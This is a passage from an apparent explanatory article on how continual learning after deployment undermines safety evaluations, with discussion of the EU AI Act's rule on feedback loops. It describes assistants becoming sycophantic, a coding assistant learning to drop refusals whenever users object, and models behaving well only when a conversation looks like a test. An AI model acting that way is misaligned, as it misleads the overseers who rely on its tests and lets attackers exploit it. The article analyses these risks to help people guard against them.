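With four categories, $C$ is −1.39 if each has a probability of 25%. It rises to −0.59 if one has 85% and the others have 5% each. When $C$ exceeds its own running average, the method restores some layers to their original weights, starting with those closest to the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. It restores more layers the further $C$ is above the average. An additional penalty pulls important weights back towards values they had before the reset.

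By contrast, full resets at fixed intervals caused sudden drops in accuracy, from which the classifier needed time to recover. These resets could also come too late to prevent a collapse, or when none was needed. Lim and colleagues report a 44% improvement over the best earlier method on the hardest benchmark.

This warning signal would be less useful for an assistant. An image classifier that suddenly labels everything a dog is probably failing, but an assistant may give many similar answers because users ask similar questions. A model can also become more sycophantic while its answers remain varied. Selective resets are therefore better at preventing collapse than at removing a particular wrong lesson, especially if nobody knows which layers contain it.

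### Can testing keep up with a model that keeps learning?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) makes the same argument about safety tests as *In-Cell Learning*, that a result applies only to the weights that were tested. Safety training and later lessons change the same weights, so learning from users could unintentionally weaken a model's refusals.

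One of its examples involves a coding assistant that refuses some security requests. Users object that they are professionals testing their own systems, and most of them are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from their satisfaction, it may start complying whenever somebody objects. That correlation would be spurious, since objecting doesn't make a request legitimate. An attacker could later get help by making the same objection, and the results of the original refusal test would no longer reflect how the assistant behaves.

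Developers can test every checkpoint before releasing it. Cursor requires each version of Composer to pass evaluations before release, so its users receive the weights it tested. This addresses much of the concern when a model is updated in batches. It doesn't help when a model updates its weights during a conversation, and it becomes expensive if millions of users each have their own adapter.

Even for a shared model, a short update cycle leaves little time to find rare failures. Suppose a serious failure normally happens in one conversation in 1,000, and an update doubles the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, the operator needs about 23,500 conversations with each version. If the failure normally happens in one conversation in a million, the operator needs about 23.5 million with each version. Targeted tests can find some rare failures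 much faster, but only if the testers know what to look for.

Some harm also takes longer than a cycle to appear. A user who receives a false booking confirmation may discover the problem weeks later, after dozens of newer checkpoints. Small declines can also accumulate. Suppose a release test allows accuracy to fall by 0.2 percentage points from the previous checkpoint, because a change that small could be due to chance. With a new checkpoint every five hours, the model could lose almost a percentage point of accuracy a day and still pass every test. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older version would reveal this decline.

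Repeated testing also gives faulty checkpoints more chances to pass by luck. If a test misses 5% of faulty checkpoints, there is a 51% chance that at least one of 14 faulty checkpoints will pass. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that a model may learn from being tested and behave well only when a conversation looks like a test. Keeping test conversations out of the training log reduces this risk, but developers can still unintentionally adapt the model to a familiar set of tests. Slower reviews with new questions therefore remain useful even if every checkpoint passes an automated test.

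The same article suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and evaluating it again if it exceeds that limit. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* similarly argues against releasing agents to the public if their updates can carry them arbitrarily far from the tested checkpoint. Such a limit needs a good measure of distance. In the book experiments by Luo and colleagues, the closed loop moved the weights least, so a limit based only on weight changes could have stopped the healthy model first. Changes in behaviour are more relevant, but measuring them depends on the chosen prompts.

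The Oxford article also suggests keeping detailed records of updates and separating the parts of a model that implement safety from the parts that learn. Interpretability researchers might be able to check after each update whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact. This could reveal damage before it affects the model's answers, but according to the article, the necessary tools don't exist yet.

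### The EU's rule on feedback loops

The EU's AI Act has a rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release, although the Oxford article describes current regulation, including the Act, as assuming a clear line between development and deployment. Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence such a system's future inputs, and to take appropriate measures against any of these feedback loops that remain.

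The rule covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An ordinary chat assistant isn't covered merely because it learns from its users. The rule sets a goal but doesn't prescribe a method. Under Article 43(4), changes that the developer planned and documented for the original conformity assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't trigger a new assessment. This lets a system keep learning within limits set in advance, but wrong lessons from users' reactions are hard to plan for.

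Suppose a company uses a model to rank job applicants and updates it according to whom recruiters interview. Recruiters mostly read the applications at the top of the list, so the log contains little evidence about applicants the model ranked too low. Training on that log could strengthen the original bias. The developer could reduce the problem by randomly moving some lower-ranked applicants up the list and recording how likely each applicant was to be seen. Recruiters would spend time on some weaker applications, but the next update would have evidence about applicants they might otherwise not have seen.
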